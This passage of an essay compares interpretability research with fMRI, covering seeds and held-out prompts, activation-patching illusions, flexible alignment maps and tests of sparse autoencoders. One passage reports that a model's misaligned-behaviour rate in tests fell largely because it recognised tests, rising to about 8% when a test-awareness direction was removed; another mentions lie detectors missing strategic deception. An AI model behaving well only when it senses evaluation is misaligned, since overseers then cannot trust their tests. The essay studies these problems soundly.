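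Some researchers already do this or something close to it. *Copying Before Suppression* calculates uncertainty by resampling whole templates and then the prompts within them, so that many prompts with the same wording don't count as independent evidence. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports circuit experiments with 30 seeds and separate prompts for discovery, validation and final testing. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that outside auditors repeat a study's main results with new seeds and equivalent prompts on held-out data. Its worked example is a model that flags possible heart attacks from short descriptions of patients. Relying on a circuit that holds for only one way of describing the symptoms could harm those patients.

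## How far does the comparison between fMRI and interpretability hold?

Interpretability researchers work much like the early fMRI laboratories did. They search thousands of places for the few that matter and present the results as attractive pictures, such as heat maps and circuit diagrams. Their tools are also easy to use. On Neuronpedia, a website that displays the features of published autoencoders, anyone can type in a sentence and see which features activate. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, noted that the features that activate on an arbitrary sentence don't all have a clear explanation.

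### What researchers can do with a network

A researcher who has a network's weights can read its activations exactly. The same text gives the same activations every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so interpretability doesn't have the low test-retest reliability that weakened fMRI studies of personality. The remaining randomness comes from the choice of prompts and from the training of the network and the interpretability tools.

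Researchers can also change any part of a network and then restore it. They can rarely do this with a brain, though the case of the man who saw faces warp is an exception.

Interpretability also has better controls, such as untrained networks. The closest equivalents in fMRI were scans of a dead fish and of people at rest, and the resting scans contained pulse and breathing signals.

These advantages depend on having the weights, which companies keep private for many of their strongest models. They also shrink when a model picks its words at random and uses outside tools over a long task, because repeated runs may differ.

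### Two pathways for one job

A probe can find a property that a network represents but never uses, so researchers intervene on parts of the network to see which ones affect the output. Intervening gives much better evidence than a correlation, but it can still mislead. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they switched off one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated, so a part can matter even if switching it off changes little.

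In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues work through a minimal example. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1, so the network simply repeats its input. To look for a circuit, a researcher keeps some of the parts, fixes the others at 0 and compares the outputs:

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, with A set to 1 | X = 0, with B set to 1 |
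| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit of A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit of A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit of B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A alone, B alone and the pair all match the network perfectly on ordinary inputs. Testing more inputs can't distinguish the three, since 0 and 1 are the only possible inputs. A researcher who instead switches off one part at a time sees no change and may conclude that neither part matters.

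Choosing the smallest circuit makes things worse, because it rules out the correct answer, the pair. It also leaves A and B tied. Swapping the two parts leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between them.

Setting the values of A and B directly solves the problem. When X is 0 and A is set to 1, the whole network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0 because it treats A as irrelevant. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way. This is activation patching, since 1 is the value that A or B would have in a run with the other input.

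In this example it is obvious which interventions to try. In a large network, some pathways may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits. Correcting for multiple tests was enough in the dead salmon study, but it can't help here because the candidates' match with the network on ordinary inputs isn't due to chance.

### A direction the network does not use

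Researchers also patch single directions in a layer's activations, often using a computer search to find the direction whose patch best produces the expected change in the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this search can find a direction the network doesn't normally use.

Their toy network turns an input x into three internal numbers, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The input reaches the output only through h₃, because h₂ is always 0 and the output doesn't use h₁.

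Suppose the input is 1, which makes the internal numbers (1, 0, 1). A researcher patches in the value from a run with input 5, along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, so the patch adds 2 to each. The internal numbers become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what input 5 would give. The patch achieves this by using the variation in h₁ to activate h₂, which is inactive in every normal run, but the result makes it look as if this direction carried the input.

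The same thing happened in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model has to name the person mentioned only once. The researchers patched in activations from sentences with the two names in the opposite order and measured how much the model's preference for the right name, expressed as a logit difference, fell. A 100% drop means the preference is gone, and a larger drop means the model prefers the wrong name.

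| What they patched | Fall in preference | Fall after removing the part that nothing reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of layer 8's MLP, a block that processes each token separately | −8% | not applicable |
| Best direction in that block | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Best direction in the running total that all layers add to | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Wang's group had found no significant contribution from this block, and patching all of it slightly helped the model. Yet one direction inside it seemed to carry almost half the effect. Such directions are easy to find because at least 2,304 of the block's 3,072 dimensions don't affect anything later in the network. The last column provides a good check, since the direction in the running total kept nearly all of its effect while the one in the block lost most of it.

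Makelov and colleagues think the same mechanism explains why researchers can change a fact in a model by editing weights in a place where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model stores the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the real-world examples to how Makelov's group trained and evaluated its directions. The toy network partly supports the objection, since rotating its three internal numbers turns the illusory direction into the working one, as Makelov's group acknowledged. The objection seems weaker for a real model, where such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

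### Matching a network to any algorithm

Some researchers make the larger claim that a network implements a particular algorithm. For the two-name task, the algorithm might first work out the order of the names and then use it to choose one. To test this, they train an alignment map that translates the network's activations into new coordinates. Some of these coordinates should hold the algorithm's intermediate result, in this case the order of the names. They swap those coordinates between two runs and check whether the output changes as it would if the network used the algorithm. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these predictions that are correct.

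Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map between a network and an algorithm can take any form, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves all the information about the input. It shows only that a perfect map exists, and researchers might not be able to find it from limited data.

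Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that flexible maps can often match an algorithm to a network, even one that can't do the task. On the two-name task, flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights. One Pythia model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map scored close to 100% at every stage of training. Linear maps, which only rotate or reflect the activations, followed the model's real performance more closely. This makes them look more trustworthy, though Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

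The flexible maps also had low accuracy when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences. In a separate task, where a small network compared pairs of inputs, one of the three algorithms stayed at about 50% whichever map the team used. Testing on separate data revealed the error, as it does with circular analysis.

Restricting the maps to linear ones does not fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can also combine unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject ended up controlling whether the verb was singular or plural. The model might still store the real feature in some other form.

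*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a similar dispute in neuroscience, where researchers usually link brain recordings to a computational model by linear regression. Some critics find this too permissive, while others find it too restrictive. The paper reports no known case of a pretrained language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, so linear maps are a reasonable default, but using them still assumes that the variables are stored linearly.

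### Is usefulness a better test?

Because explanations are hard to verify, some researchers prefer to test whether a tool helps with a task that anyone can score. Smith and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders this way, using them to detect harmful requests to a chat model. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply. They expected a probe that used only a few readable features to be less affected by accidental patterns in the training data.

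Ordinary linear probes on the activations were nearly perfect, even on the new examples. A probe on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on the new examples. Linear probes that used only the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

The autoencoders did help the team notice accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as a closing bracket. Correcting those differences may have helped the ordinary probes, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods could also find such problems. It also found that autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on single datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought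 no consistent gain.

Google DeepMind's team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, described a further shift late that year, from reverse-engineering whole networks to work that researchers can check on today's models. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends giving each project a proxy task, an objective test that stands in for a larger goal, and trying the simplest methods first. The team regretted judging its autoencoders mostly by how well they reproduced activations with few features, because it was unclear what a better score meant.

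Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests fell to zero, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction linked to recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better.

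The example also shows why a useful result needs a control. Disturbing a model's activations might cause misbehaviour by itself, and Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. One check would be to subtract random directions of the same size. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues more generally that a benchmark without a control or a measure of uncertainty can still produce a false positive like the one in the dead salmon study.

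The control a researcher needs depends on the claim. To claim only that a probe detects harmful requests, a researcher needs to show that it beats simple alternatives on new data, as in Smith's test. That claim doesn't require a comparison with an untrained network, but the claim that the model has learned to represent harm does.

A tool can also do well on a proxy task and fail at the real one. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. Lie detection with fMRI had a similar problem, because laboratory tests on volunteers were a poor guide to how well it would work on defendants. A failed benchmark can mislead too, if the task didn't suit the tool. Smith's team later became less confident in its reasons for expecting autoencoders to do well.

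### Exploring without correction

Researchers who are only looking for ideas have a good case for skipping the correction for multiple comparisons. Suppose 20 of 10,000 features really relate to sentiment, and a test at an uncorrected cut-off of 0.001 detects each real one 80% of the time. The search returns about 16 real features and 10 false ones. The researcher then tests these 26 on an equal number of new prompts, with a Bonferroni correction for 26 tests. About 14 real features pass, and the chance that any false one does is about 2%. Correcting the original search for all 10,000 tests would have kept only about 7 real features.

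A second test is easy to run on a network, whereas in fMRI it means recruiting and scanning more people. Lieberman and Cunningham's claim that false positives disappear when later tests fail to reproduce them is therefore more plausible in interpretability, provided that someone runs the second test and reports the failures.

Uncorrected fMRI results were a problem largely because papers presented them as findings. Google DeepMind's interpretability team treats exploration as a separate stage, which it aims to limit to about two weeks. It then looks for a proxy task that can validate the idea and moves on if it can't find one.

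### What shared tools did

In fMRI, errors such as FSL's lenient default and the bug in AFNI spread through shared software. Shared resting scans let Eklund's team measure the effect of these errors, but by then the formula behind the cluster tests was 22 years old.

Interpretability researchers also share tools. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) write in *Gemma Scope* that the expense of training a full set of autoencoders limits research outside industry. Google DeepMind therefore released a set for its Gemma 2 models. When Smith and colleagues got disappointing results with the autoencoders for the chat version, they suspected the training data, which was general text formatted as user prompts, without the model's own replies. Training on real conversations improved the results, though not enough to match an ordinary probe. Any outside study that used the original release would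 have had the same weakness without its researchers knowing.

The team also criticised a standard way of scoring autoencoders, which is to average the interpretability of features picked at random from the dictionary. Suppose a dictionary has 990 rare features that score 0.9 and 10 vague ones that score 0.5 but account for half of all the activity. The ordinary average is 0.896. Weighting each feature by how often it is active gives 0.7, which is a better guide to what a researcher would see on a typical sentence.

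Public models can be used in interpretability as public scans were in fMRI. The Pythia models come with copies saved at many stages of training, and Sutter's group used these to show that its maps fitted a model that had not yet learned the task. Any laboratory can download the same copies and repeat the test. A group releasing a new interpretability tool could first run it on untrained networks and publish the error rate with the tool.
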